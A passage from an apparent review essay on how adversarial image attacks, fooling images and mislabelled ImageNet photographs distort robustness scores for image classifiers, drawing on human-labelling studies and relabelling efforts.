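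Other features of the study could have made the count too high. The three labellers got more than a tenth of the unaltered photographs wrong, so some of the 727 were probably hard to recognise before the attack. All three belonged to the team whose classifier was being tested. The labelling page showed a running score of how often they were right and how often they agreed with the network, which might have influenced their later answers. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that three people is a small sample, and they put some of the images online as a quiz so others could check.

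Another problem is that the new score of 79.49% excludes invalid images only from the classifier's errors. If, say, 10% of the 7,371 "correct" images were also invalid, removing them would lower the score to 77.7%. The ceiling of 90.46% depends on the same unchecked images, and would be lower if people got any of them wrong.

One could also argue that the classifier should be marked correct on the deceptive images, since it gave the answer most people gave. Counting those 284 as correct and dropping only the ambiguous ones would raise the score slightly, to 80.1%.

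Deleting the same 727 photographs from the test for every other classifier would be a mistake, because AutoAttack makes new images for each classifier it attacks. A photograph of a horse that it turned into a dog for this classifier might still look like a horse after an attack on a weaker one, and the weaker classifier's error would then be real. Labellers would have to check the new images for each classifier.

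### ImageNet photographs with two right answers

An attack can also produce a false error without removing the original class. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) attacked a standard ImageNet classifier on 20 classes and reduced its accuracy from 77.31% to 7.96%. They showed each altered photograph and the classifier's new answer to five Mechanical Turk workers and asked whether that class was relevant to the image. They counted the answer as correct if at least four workers said yes.

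The workers accepted 22.01% of the answers, which lowered the error rate from 92.04% to 76.78%. These figures are consistent only if the 22.01% refers to the images that the classifier got right before the attack and wrong after it. Those images were 69.35% of the total (77.31 − 7.96), and 22.01% of that is about 15.26 points, which matches the fall in the error rate. The photographs that the classifier got wrong before the attack still counted as errors. In a separate test on ordinary photographs, the same check by workers had lowered the error rate from 22.69% to 9.47%. If both corrections applied to the attacked images, the error rate would be nearer 64%.

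One of the photographs shows a jeep with a red cross on it. After the attack, the classifier labelled the image "ambulance". The red cross was in the original photograph, and both it and the jeep were still there after the attack, so the classifier had moved from one defensible label to another.

For this reason, the 22.01% can't be compared directly with the 727 invalid images on CIFAR-10. Stock and Cisse did not ask the workers whether the original label still applied, and for many images it probably did. Workers who judge one class at a time also tend to be lenient. When Stock and Cisse showed only the eight regions that mattered most to the classifier's answer, acceptance rose to 30.80%. This sometimes drew attention to a real object, such as a tripod, and sometimes hid the context that would have ruled the answer out.

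### Hurried viewers

People may also answer wrongly because they had too little time to look. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, made images that fooled ten ImageNet classifiers at once. They changed each pixel value by at most 32 out of 255, which was enough for people to notice. Participants saw each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns that cut short their processing of it. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

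Participants made more mistakes on the attacked images than on the originals. To check that this wasn't just due to poorer image quality, Elsayed and colleagues turned the same pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped pattern caused fewer mistakes. In another test, neither option was correct. Participants might see an aeroplane that the attack had altered towards "dog", and have to choose between cat and dog. They picked the attack's target more often than chance.

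With unlimited time, people generally still recognised the original class. Elsayed and colleagues therefore argue that they had fooled hurried viewers without changing what the images showed. A labeller who rushes through a validity check could make the same mistakes, leading a researcher to conclude wrongly that the attack had removed the class.

Which classifier the attack targeted seems to matter more than how long people had to look. Elsayed and colleagues attacked standard classifiers, while the images that fool unhurried people mostly come from attacks on robust ones. Time pressure does not explain the invalid images on CIFAR-10, because those labellers could look for as long as they liked. It is also unlikely to explain the results of Gaziv and colleagues, who found little difference between viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

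*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a more recent example. Fort had helped design a defence that looks at an image at several resolutions and combines answers from several layers of a network. Another team reported that its attack had reduced the defence's accuracy to almost zero. But the attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round started from the previous round's altered image instead of the original. A limit of 8/255 per round could therefore add up to 160/255, enough to obscure a photograph with noise. The team acknowledged the error.

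Fort then attacked a stronger version of the defence on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, while staying within the limit. The defence's accuracy was above 20%, and Fort writes that the successful attacks "not infrequently" changed what people saw as well. In one image a house became a road, and in another the sea became a mountain. Most of a lecture audience agreed with the classifier about both images.

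Two images are weak evidence for "not infrequently". The audience chose from a short list of classes, and Fort gives no count of how many other successful attacks people looked at. Fort also helped design the defence, and so has a reason to think its errors are excusable. The examples fit the pattern on CIFAR-10, but only a count like the one by Bartoldson and colleagues could establish how common such cases are.

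### When people change their answer and the classifier doesn't

The invalid images discussed so far make classifiers look worse than they are, but others can make them look better. If an attack changes an image of a horse so that people see a dog, and the classifier still answers "horse", the usual test counts the answer as correct although it is now wrong.

Tramèr and colleagues call such an image an invariance adversarial example. In the notation of the first section, where $o$ is the human answer and $\bot$ means that people cannot label the image, a small change turns $x$ into an image $x^*$ for which

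$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad o(x^*) \neq o(x), \qquad o(x^*) \neq \bot$$

The researchers made these images from MNIST digits. For each digit, they looked for a training image of a different digit that nearly matched it after a slight shift or rotation. They then changed the original towards that image as far as the limit on pixel changes allowed. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

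The automatic method changed the perceived digit in 37 of 100 images when pixel changes were limited to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The handmade changes succeeded 88% of the time.

They then tested a classifier with a mathematical proof of robustness, which guaranteed that it would give the original label for at least 87% of test digits, whatever an attacker did within the 0.4 limit. It gave the original label for 96% of the 100 automatic images, consistent with the proof. But people no longer saw the original digit in many of the altered images, so the guaranteed label was often wrong. The classifier agreed with people on only 63% of the automatic images and 12% of the handmade ones.

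Robust classifiers did worse than undefended ones on this test. With a limit of 0.3, the automatic method changed the digit people saw in 21 images. An undefended network gave the same label as people on a third of those images, and a network adversarially trained with the same limit did so on none. It had been trained to keep the same label despite changes up to that size, including the ones that turn one digit into another.

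A smaller limit would help, but no single limit is right for every image. Tramèr and colleagues define the smallest change that gives an image $x$ with label $y$ a different class as

$$\epsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : o(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}$$

Suppose the limit on the size of a change is above $\epsilon^*(x)$, the size of the smallest change that removes the original class from image $x$. A classifier that keeps its original label under every allowed change must then get some of the altered images wrong. If the limit is below $\epsilon^*(x)$, the classifier may still fail on larger changes that don't remove the class. In one ImageNet photograph, a change of total size 19 replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, well below the 30 that Gaziv and colleagues allowed. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible.

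A better measure of distance could in principle separate the two cases by always placing images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification problem. Anyone who had one could classify a new image perfectly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

The MNIST limits are much larger than those for photographs. A limit of 0.4, or 102/255, is nearly 13 times the usual one for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues expected the problem to appear on photographs once classifiers became robust to larger changes. They cite experiments in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10, and one in which a change of 16/255 made an ImageNet cat look like a print on a shower curtain.

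Pixel changes of up to 8/255 may already remove the original class from some CIFAR-10 images. Bartoldson and colleagues found that adversarial training can produce invalid images. In their example, a training attack turned a horse into something between a horse and a dog, and the classifier learned to call it a horse. If the final test contains similar images, some of the 7,371 successes are really errors. Nobody has labelled the attacked test images, so it is unclear whether the usual score is too low or too high overall.

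### Robust accuracy in 2026

The most widely used leaderboard for these scores is RobustBench, which tests every listed classifier with AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compiled its results in July 2026. The best classifier for each dataset scored as follows:

| | CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 | ImageNet, limit 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 93.6% | 78.80% |
| Robust accuracy | 75.28% | 62.12% |
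| Lost to the attack | 18.3 points | 16.7 points |

The newest classifier on the RobustBench leaderboard dates from 2024. RobustBench scores classifiers on attacked test images using the original labels, and the procedure Bunzel describes has no step for removing invalid images.

The leading score on CIFAR-10 is 1.6 points above the one Bartoldson and colleagues reported, but removing the invalid images raised their score by 5.8 points. Small gaps near the top of the leaderboard could therefore come from differences in how many invalid images each classifier was tested on. If the human ceiling of 90.46% is about right, the best classifier is 15 points short of human performance, rather than the 25 points that a ceiling of 100% would imply.

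No comparable human count exists for ImageNet at the 4/255 limit. The attack adds 16.7 percentage points to the leading classifier's error rate, so it can have created errors by removing the original class in at most 16.7% of the test images. The other 21.2 points are errors on unaltered photographs. Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of ImageNet's validation labels are incorrect, so correcting the original labels might change the robust score as much as checking the attacked images would.

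## Meaningless images that classifiers label with confidence

Some meaningless images are produced by accident, when a generator fails or an attack changes an image too much. Others come from searching directly for the images a classifier labels most confidently. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran such a search on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, and on a classifier of MNIST digits. They had hoped for recognisable pictures, but most of the results looked like static or abstract patterns, and the classifiers labelled many of them with more than 99% confidence.

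They used an evolutionary algorithm, which works by trial and error:

1. Start with random images and show them to the classifier.
2. For each class, keep the image that gets the highest confidence so far.
3. Pick one of the kept images, change it at random and show it to the classifier again.
4. If the new image beats the current best for any class, keep it in place of the old one, and return to step 3.

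How the images looked depended on how the algorithm stored them. One version stored every pixel separately, which produced coloured static. The other stored a small formula that turns a pixel's position into a colour. Changing the formula affects the whole picture at once, so these images had stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes.

| Classifier trained on | How the image was stored | Generations | Median confidence |
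|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Pixel by pixel | 200 | 99.99% |
| MNIST | As a formula | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | Pixel by pixel | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet | As a formula | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The 88.11% confidence is similar to AlexNet's confidence on ordinary photographs. Static worked less well on ImageNet, but for 45 classes the search still found images of static that AlexNet labelled with at least 99% confidence.

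Nguyen and colleagues also used gradient ascent, which repeatedly calculates and makes the small pixel change that most increases the classifier's confidence in a chosen class. The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable, but the classifier labelled them with 99.99% confidence.

For classifiers trained on small datasets, random static is often enough to produce a confident label. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a digit classifier 10,000 images of random static, and it assigned more than 50% probability to a single digit for 98.35% of them. Of these confident labels, 45.3% were "five" and none were "eight". Getting a particular label takes slightly more work, but on CIFAR-10 a single gradient step from random static produced the chosen class 75.3% of the time on average.

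Newer networks also have this problem. *SPOOF* (2025) repeats the evolutionary attacks on convolutional networks and on transformers, a newer design. It also introduces a simpler search that produces almost empty images, which the networks still label with high confidence.

### How a classifier can be confident about nothing

An ImageNet classifier turns its score $s_i$ for each class $i$ into a probability with the softmax function:

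$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{s_j}}$$

The classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between the class scores. If "starfish" scores 12 and the other 999 classes score 0, the probability of "starfish" is 99.4%. If "starfish" scores 2 and the others score −10, it is still 99.4%. The probability therefore measures how much better "starfish" fits than the other classes, assuming that one of the 1,000 is correct, rather than how much the image looks like a starfish.

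A few features that set one class apart from the rest are enough to give an image a high probability for that class. The evolved "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many of the images repeated such a feature. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, AlexNet's confidence often fell slightly, which suggests that it was adding up local details regardless of whether they formed an object.

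The search did worst on dogs and cats. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this may be because ImageNet has so many similar breeds, since a high score for a second class lowers the probability of the first. In the example above, a second class scoring 11 would lower it from 99.4% to 73%. They also suggest that the large number of dog and cat photographs may have made the network harder to fool on those classes.

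Training does little to prevent this behaviour. The network learns to separate photographs of the listed classes, which occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, but its boundaries divide the whole space. Goodfellow and colleagues add that networks behave much like linear functions, whose scores become more extreme further from the training data. They also tested a radial basis function network, which gives a high score only to inputs near a learned example. It made no confident mistakes on static, but such networks generalise poorly to ordinary images.

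One remedy is to add a "none of these" output. Nguyen and colleagues retrained AlexNet with a 1,001st class containing 9,000 of the evolved images. When they ran the search again, the median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. On MNIST, the same remedy failed even after 15 rounds of retraining.

The retrained network had apparently learned what formula-generated images look like in general, so the improvement on ImageNet may have had little to do with recognising that an image is meaningless. Nguyen and colleagues also showed the network 70 pictures from PicBreeder, a website where visitors had used the same kind of formula to breed pictures they liked. The pictures were recognisable, but the network put 45 of them in the new class.

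### Can people tell what the classifier saw?

Nguyen and colleagues described their images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", but they had not tested this on people. Zhou and Firestone (2018) tested it in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, using 48 of the formula-based images and 8 of the static ones. They recruited about 200 people online for each experiment. In most experiments, they told subjects that a machine had labelled each image and asked them to guess the machine's label.

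The table gives two measures of how well people matched the machine. Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of subjects who matched it more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and calculated how often the average subject matched the machine.

| What subjects chose between | Subjects above chance | Average match | Match expected by chance |
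|---|---|---|---|
| The machine's label and a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| The machine's first and second choices | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| All 48 labels, guessing the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| All 48 labels, answering "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Eight static images, given one label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |

The results of the two experiments with 48 labels look very different under the two measures. A subject who matched the machine on 2 of the 48 images counted as above chance, as did half of those who matched it on exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of people guessing at random would count as above chance by this standard. None of the 335 subjects matched the machine on half or more of the images.

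Agreement also varied greatly between images. When subjects answered "What is this?", a majority chose the machine's label for only one image, "chainlink fence". That image looks like a chain-link fence, so the classifier was right and the image should not count as a fooling image. For most of the others, subjects' answers were spread over many labels, and the machine's label ranked about tenth on average.

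### How a short list creates agreement

People can match a classifier's label without recognising anything in the image. Suppose a classifier labels an orange-yellow blob "bagel", and only 10 of the 48 labels, including "bagel", are plausible for something of that colour. A person who picks one of those 10 at random will match the classifier 10% of the time, about the rate in the table.

Now suppose that the same person has to choose between "bagel" and one of the other 47 labels, picked at random. In 38 cases out of 47 the colour rules out the other label, and in the remaining 9 the person guesses. The expected match is

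$$\frac{38}{47} + \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{9}{47} \approx 90\%$$

The actual figure was lower, at 74%, presumably because many images gave people no useful clue. But the example shows that colour alone could produce high agreement when the list is short.

Zhou and Firestone recognised this problem, so they also had subjects choose between the machine's first and second choices. For the blob these were "bagel" and "pretzel", both round and golden. Subjects still preferred the first choice, and Zhou and Firestone concluded that the subjects were noticing something deeper than colour. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the machine's second choice isn't necessarily the most tempting alternative for a person, since the machine had assigned nearly all its confidence to the first.

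They tested this by choosing the alternative labels themselves rather than at random. AlexNet had labelled one image, an orange curve, "volcano". Subjects were offered "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which could plausibly show such a curve. Across ten images with four options each, subjects agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance. With random alternatives, they agreed with it 49.8% of the time.

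Four more experiments varied the images:

- **Different images for the same class.** A separate group picked the most and least convincing of five evolved images for each of ten classes. Agreement was well above chance for the most convincing images and below chance for the least convincing, although the classifier was equally confident about both.
- **Images that fooled a digit classifier.** With ten options, people matched the machine about 26% of the time on ImageNet images. On MNIST images they were barely above the 10% expected by chance for the formula-based ones, and at chance for static.
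- **New static.** Dujmović and colleagues used gradients to turn random static into images that AlexNet or ResNet-18, a later network, labelled with over 99% confidence. People saw three of these and tried to pick the one that matched a given class. They did no better than chance, and no single image was significantly above it.
- **Images that fool many networks.** For 20 images, at least nine of ten networks confidently gave the same label. People agreed with that label more often than chance when the alternatives were random, and less often than chance when they were tempting.

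In the experiments with tempting alternatives, the researchers could see which labels suited an image, so they were almost certain to find some that other people would prefer to the machine's. Firestone made this objection in a signed review, which the journal published with the reply by Dujmović and colleagues. He also argued that his paper with Zhou set out only to refute the claim that the images were "totally" unrecognisable, for which any reliable agreement is enough, and reported that Nguyen had since accepted that the phrase might have been an overstatement. Dujmović and colleagues replied that Nguyen's team had claimed only that such images were possible, and that Zhou and Firestone had drawn broader conclusions about the similarity of human and machine vision.

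Many of the 48 images hint at their label, but most of these hints are too weak for a person to name the object without help. The new static is the best evidence that some images are meaningless to people, because subjects could not match it to a class even with five example photographs beside it.

Every subject had to pick a label or an image, so neither team can say how many people would have answered "nothing". Zhou and Firestone think it unlikely that subjects truly recognised most of the images. They compare the images to a cloud that looks like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog. A classifier's list of labels has no way to express this distinction, which a person can make.

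### Photographs altered until people give up

The evolved images never showed an object. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, starts instead with a photograph that the classifier labels correctly, and alters it drastically while keeping the classifier's answer the same. In a pixel-bounded attack the change must be small and the answer must differ. Here both conditions are reversed:

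$$D(x, x') > \epsilon_l \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') = y$$

$D(x, x')$ is the total size of the change to the photograph $x$, $\epsilon_l$ is now a minimum, and $y$ is the original label. At each step, the attack changes the pixels to make the classifier more confident in $y$. If the result is too close to the original photograph, the attack pushes it further away.

On CIFAR-10, the largest changes had a total size of 16, about nine times the maximum possible under the usual limit of 8/255 per colour value. ResNet-18 still gave every image its original label with nearly 100% confidence.

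Five people labelled a sample of the images, choosing one of the ten classes or "cannot tell" for each. Borji measures the gap between model and human as the difference in how often they give the original label.

| Size of the change | People who gave the original label | "Cannot tell" | Gap | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 7% | 15 points | 40 |
| 2.5 | 88% | 0% | 12 points | 17 |
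| 5 | 63% | 11% | 37 points | 19 |
| 8 | 37% | 37% | 63 points | 19 |
| 12 | 9% | 78% | 91 points | 23 |
| 16 | 8% | 83% | 92 points | 12 |

The samples are small, and the 8% in the last row is one answer out of twelve. But the trend is too strong to be an accident, and the extra "cannot tell" button makes the result easier to interpret than those of the forced-choice experiments. In the last two rows combined, people said "cannot tell" 28 times out of 35 and chose a wrong class only about four times. The attack rarely made one object look like another and mostly left people unable to identify any object, although a single button cannot separate unclear images from meaningless ones.

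As a comparison, Borji added random noise of the same total size to the photographs. People did about equally badly on those, naming the original class 5% of the time at size 16. So the attack hides the object from people about as well as random noise does, but it is unusual in leaving the classifier confident.

Borji had too few human answers for finer comparisons, and used other models as stand-ins for people. A second CIFAR-10 network still gave the original label for 48.5% of the most heavily altered images. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, gave the original label for 24% of them, and for 33% of altered photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The second network gave the original label about six times as often as people did, so it seems a poor substitute for them.

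Borji then tested three detectors meant to flag unfamiliar inputs, setting each to wrongly flag 5% of ordinary photographs.

Two of the detectors use only the classifier's output. One flags images on which the highest probability is low, and the other combines all the scores into a single "energy". Neither flagged any of the altered images, which is unsurprising because the attack raises the classifier's confidence. The third, the Mahalanobis detector, measures how far the network's internal features for an image are from those of the training images, and it flagged all the altered images.

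The 100% is weak evidence that the detector can tell when an object has become unrecognisable, because it also flagged every image with a change of size 1, and people named the original class of those images in 88% of 16 judgements. The detector must therefore have been responding to traces of the attack, whether or not people could still recognise the object. A classifier that abstained whenever this detector flagged an image would reject many images that people can label.

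An attacker who knows about the detector can also avoid it. Borji added its distance measure to the quantity that the attack minimises:

$$\text{loss}(x', y) + \lambda \, d_{\text{Maha}}(x')$$

With $\lambda = 0.001$, detection dropped from 100% to 0%, while the classifier still gave the original label every time and the changes stayed just as large. Detection also depends on the network. On a small vision transformer, the same kind of detector caught at most half of the images, even when the attack was not designed to evade it.

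Adversarial training did not stop Borji's attack either. Under a standard pixel-bounded attack, one adversarially trained network labelled 45% of images correctly and an undefended network labelled 0%, but Borji's attack succeeded every time on both. High robust accuracy therefore does not indicate that a classifier will assign low confidence to images that people cannot recognise.

### Is a confident label an error?

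On one view, a classifier that confidently labels a meaningless image hasn't misclassified it, because the image has no correct class. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) builds this view into its definition of an adversarial example. Its ground truth gives "nonrelevant" images such as noise a separate value, much like the garbage class $\bot$. An altered image is an adversarial example only if it still belongs to the same real class as the original, so static can't qualify, however confident the classifier is. Borji's most heavily altered photographs can't qualify either, and the classifier even labelled them correctly if their original labels still count as the truth.

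Others regard the confidence itself as the mistake. *Fitted Learning* (2016) defines a fooling example as an input from outside the training distribution that a network classifies with high confidence. This definition needs no human labels, but it is too broad for judging robustness. It could include a cartoon dog that a classifier trained on photographs confidently and correctly labels as a dog.

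*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) allows for such cases. Its test starts from noise and changes it to raise the classifier's confidence. A robust model passes if its confidence stays low or if the noise comes to resemble the class. By this standard, the "chainlink fence" is a success and the static is a failure. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) likewise treats confident answers on meaningless images as a failure of uncertainty estimation, related to but distinct from adversarial examples.

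Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a mistake. Goodfellow notes that the research community has no standard definition of an adversarial example, and prefers one that covers any input designed to cause a mistake, measured against correct behaviour. Static has no right label, so it can cause a mistake only if correct behaviour includes detecting when no label fits.

A stricter standard has practical value because someone may act on the classifier's answer. Nguyen and colleagues imagine a face-recognition camera that accepts a pattern of noise as an authorised person, which would be a security failure even though the noise has no correct label. However, an ordinary ImageNet classifier has no output for rejecting an image, so the fault may lie with whoever used it without a check for unsuitable images.

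The choice can change a robustness score considerably. Suppose a test has 1,000 altered photographs. People still see the original class in 800 of them, and the classifier gets 600 of those right. The other 200 are meaningless, but the classifier gives them all the original label, 150 of them with more than 50% confidence. The last column shows what happens if the researcher doubles the number of meaningless images and the classifier behaves the same way.

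| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score | With 400 meaningless images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the original label | (600 + 200)/1,000 | 80% | 83.3% |
| No class, so no error | 600/800 | 75% | 75% |
| Confidence above 50% is an error | (600 + 50)/1,000 | 65% | 58.3% |

The first rule gives the classifier credit for labels that people can't confirm. The third counts those labels against it, so the score depends on how many meaningless images the researcher chose to include. Only the second score is unaffected by that number, because it leaves those images out. It also fits the definition of a true error, which requires an image whose class people can tell. The classifier's behaviour on the other 200 images then needs a separate figure.

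A confidence threshold alone is a poor choice for that figure, because a classifier can satisfy it without learning anything. Dividing all of its scores by two before the softmax leaves every label unchanged but brings the probabilities closer together. The starfish with a score of 12 would drop from 99.4% to 29%, so a confident "error" would disappear.

Calibration is a better test because it compares confidence with how often the answers are correct. A calibrated classifier is correct on about 90% of the images to which it assigns 90% confidence, and lowering all its probabilities would make it underconfident on clear photographs. But calibration depends on which answers count as correct. Borji reports a calibration error of about zero on the altered CIFAR-10 images because he counts the original label as correct. If an answer counted as correct only when people could see that class in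 the image, the error at the largest alteration would be about 92 percentage points.

If a classifier can refuse to answer, researchers can count how many meaningless images it refuses. They also have to count the recognisable ones it refuses, as the bird-or-bicycle contest did, because otherwise a classifier that never answers would get a perfect score.

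## Test sets built from images that models get wrong

Researchers can build an adversarial test set by searching through existing, unaltered images and keeping the ones that models get wrong. But a model counts as wrong whenever its answer differs from the label, even if the label is mistaken. The number of mislabelled images in such a test set depends on how common they were among the candidates and what share of them the search keeps.

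### Wrong labels in ordinary photographs

Two teams have relabelled ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 photographs. Beyer and colleagues called their 2020 labels ReaL, for "reassessed labels". Volkov and colleagues published theirs, ReImageNet, in August 2026.

For ReaL, people judged labels that classifiers had proposed. To choose the classifiers, Beyer and colleagues had five computer vision experts label 256 photographs, then picked six of 19 models whose proposals together covered 97% of the experts' labels. If all the models' predictions matched ImageNet's label for a photograph, the team kept that label without asking anyone. Human raters judged the other 24,889 photographs, so an error that every model had learned could still be present in the half that nobody checked. For animals, ImageNet's own label counted as a vote alongside those of the five raters.

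At the end, 46,837 photographs had at least one ReaL label, and for 90.02% of them the ReaL labels included ImageNet's label. By this standard, ImageNet's label is wrong for the other 4,674 or so. If the 3,163 photographs for which raters accepted no label also count as wrong, the total is 15.7% of all 50,000, the figure that Guo uses. But raters may have been unsure about some of those photographs. If ImageNet's label was right for all of them, the total is 9.3%.

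ReImageNet distinguishes more clearly between objects that annotators are unsure about and photographs that contain no ImageNet class. Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators and gave them groups of related classes. The annotators looked through the photographs of each class and agreed on a definition before they labelled anything. They then drew a box around every object from ImageNet's 1,000 classes that a person would notice on first viewing. They could mark an object "Not sure" or a whole photograph "None of ImageNet classes", and were told to prefer "Not sure" if they had any doubt.

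In 4,150 photographs, none of the boxed objects matched ImageNet's label, and another 1,886 contained no object from any listed class. Together they make up 12.1% of the validation set. Guo sets aside the roughly 2% of photographs with an unsure annotation and gets 11.1%. Counting the unsure photographs as all correctly labelled or all mislabelled gives a range of 10.8–13.0%, much narrower than ReaL's.

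ReImageNet's annotators found objects from several classes in 33.3% of the photographs, compared with 14.9% for ReaL. Volkov and colleagues attribute this to their original instructions, which asked annotators to label every visible object. They changed the instructions after annotators began labelling objects that were only a few dozen pixels wide and recognisable only from their surroundings.

The label people give even a large object can depend on its surroundings. Two ImageNet photographs show white cream on somebody's skin. The annotators called it sunscreen in the photograph of a woman in a bikini on a beach, and body paint in the one that seemed to show a festival. Volkov and colleagues write that the cream could be either in both photographs.

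Guo compared the two relabellings on the 48,912 photographs with a decided ReImageNet annotation:

| | ReImageNet: label right | ReImageNet: label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ReaL: label right | 39,054 | 2,402 |
| ReaL: label wrong | 4,448 | 3,008 |

The two relabellings agree on 86% of the photographs, but because most labels are right, they would agree on about 77% even if each had rejected as many labels at random. Of the 9,858 labels that at least one of them rejects, both reject only 31%. The share of wrong labels is therefore 20% if one rejection is enough to count a label as wrong, and 6% if both must reject it.

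Differences in definitions may explain some of the disagreement. ReImageNet's annotators revised class names and definitions to fit the photographs. ImageNet's "tiger cat" class, for example, contains striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. Whether "tiger cat" is a wrong label for a tiger depends on the definition the annotators use.

### Which models gain from corrected labels

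Correcting the labels changes some models' scores much more than others'. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues tested this in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (March 2026), using an earlier relabelling of 31,250 ImageNet photographs from 625 classes. They compared classifiers trained on ImageNet with multimodal language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in text.

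| Model | Type | ImageNet's labels | Corrected labels | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | Multimodal | 37.1% | 47.9% | +10.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal | 68.7% | 76.7% | +7.9 |
| GPT-4o | Multimodal | 76.4% | 82.4% | +6.0 |
| EfficientNetV2-XL | Trained on ImageNet | 85.3% | 86.5% | +1.3 |
| EVA-02 | Trained on ImageNet | 90.1% | 90.0% | −0.1 |

A classifier trained on ImageNet can learn the labellers' habits as well as the objects. Beyer and colleagues cite photographs labelled "desktop computer", most of which also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that picked one of the correct labels at random would match ImageNet's label about 30% of the time. Two of the best classifiers matched it 71% of the time.

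This habit stops helping when ImageNet's label is wrong. On 1,894 photographs whose one correct label differed from ImageNet's, EVA-02 gave the correct label 27% of the time. InternVL3.5, a multimodal model with a much lower overall score, did so 39% of the time.

Kisel and colleagues accepted any answer for the 1,345 photographs that showed no listed class, which inflated the corrected scores somewhat. Without those photographs, the scores would be 81.6% for GPT-4o and 45.6% for PaliGemma 2. Volkov and colleagues later left such photographs out of both the old and the new scores. They still found gains of 5.1 to 6.1 points for three multimodal models and at most 1.2 points for classifiers trained on ImageNet, so the difference between the two types of model does not depend on that scoring rule.

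### How a failure screen concentrates wrong labels

The models that an image must defeat to pass a failure screen are its filters. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of the candidate images have wrong labels. The screen keeps a share $f$ of all candidates and a share $c$ of the wrongly labelled ones. Out of $N$ candidates, $fN$ survive, and $\pi c N$ of the survivors have wrong labels. The share of wrong labels among the survivors is therefore

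$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

The screen raises the share of wrong labels whenever $c$ is larger than $f$. This is expected, because the screen counts a model's correct answer as a failure when the photograph's label is wrong.

Guo measured the effect by running 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet over the validation set. All 66 missed ImageNet's label on 1,892 photographs, or 3.8% of the set. By ReImageNet's standard, 61% of these labels were wrong, compared with 11.1% overall. Solving the equation for $c$ gives the share of wrongly labelled photographs that survived:

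$$c = \frac{\theta f}{\pi} = \frac{0.61 \times 0.038}{0.111} \approx 21\%$$

For correctly labelled photographs, the corresponding share is

$$\frac{(1-\theta) f}{1-\pi} = \frac{0.39 \times 0.038}{0.889} \approx 1.7\%$$

A wrongly labelled photograph was thus about 12 times as likely to pass the screen as a correctly labelled one. The screen still removed nearly four fifths of the wrongly labelled photographs, because it excluded a photograph if even one classifier predicted its label.

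Many of the apparent failures were correct answers. For 71% of the survivors, at least one of the 66 classifiers had named a class that ReImageNet's annotators found in the photograph. Besides the 61% of survivors with wrong labels, 26% had correct labels but showed objects from several classes. Only 11% were the kind of image that the builder of a hard test set wants, with a correct label, a single class, and a wrong answer from every classifier.

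The problem grows as the screen becomes stricter. When a single ResNet-50 had to fail, about a quarter of the photographs survived and 28% of them had wrong labels. Guo tried 462 screens without zooming, adding more classifiers or more views of each photograph, and found that a simple curve fitted them well:

$$c = e^{a} f^{\beta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \pi e^{a} f^{\beta - 1}$$

With the fitted value $\beta = 0.528$, halving the share of images that survive the screen multiplies the share of wrong labels among them by $2^{0.472}$, or about 1.39. Tightening the screen with more classifiers had about the same effect as tightening it with more views.

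Selecting images with a more accurate classifier makes this problem worse, because it makes fewer true errors, so wrong labels account for a larger share of its apparent mistakes. That share was 18% for AlexNet on the validation set, but 42% for the most accurate classifier. On CIFAR-10, only 0.8% of the labels differ from the most common human answer, but one of Guo's strictest screens left 13 images, 7 of which had wrong labels.

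The curve gives only rough estimates for photographs that weren't used to fit it. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of 10,000 photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet, it predicted that 46% of the images that all 66 classifiers misclassified would have wrong labels. A separate human relabelling put the share at 67%.

### Replaying three published screens

Guo also applied the rules behind three published test sets to ImageNet's validation photographs, where ReImageNet supplies the correct labels.

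| Rule | Photographs that survive | Wrong labels before | Wrong labels after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D: four models fail | 10.8% | 11.1% | 41.4% |
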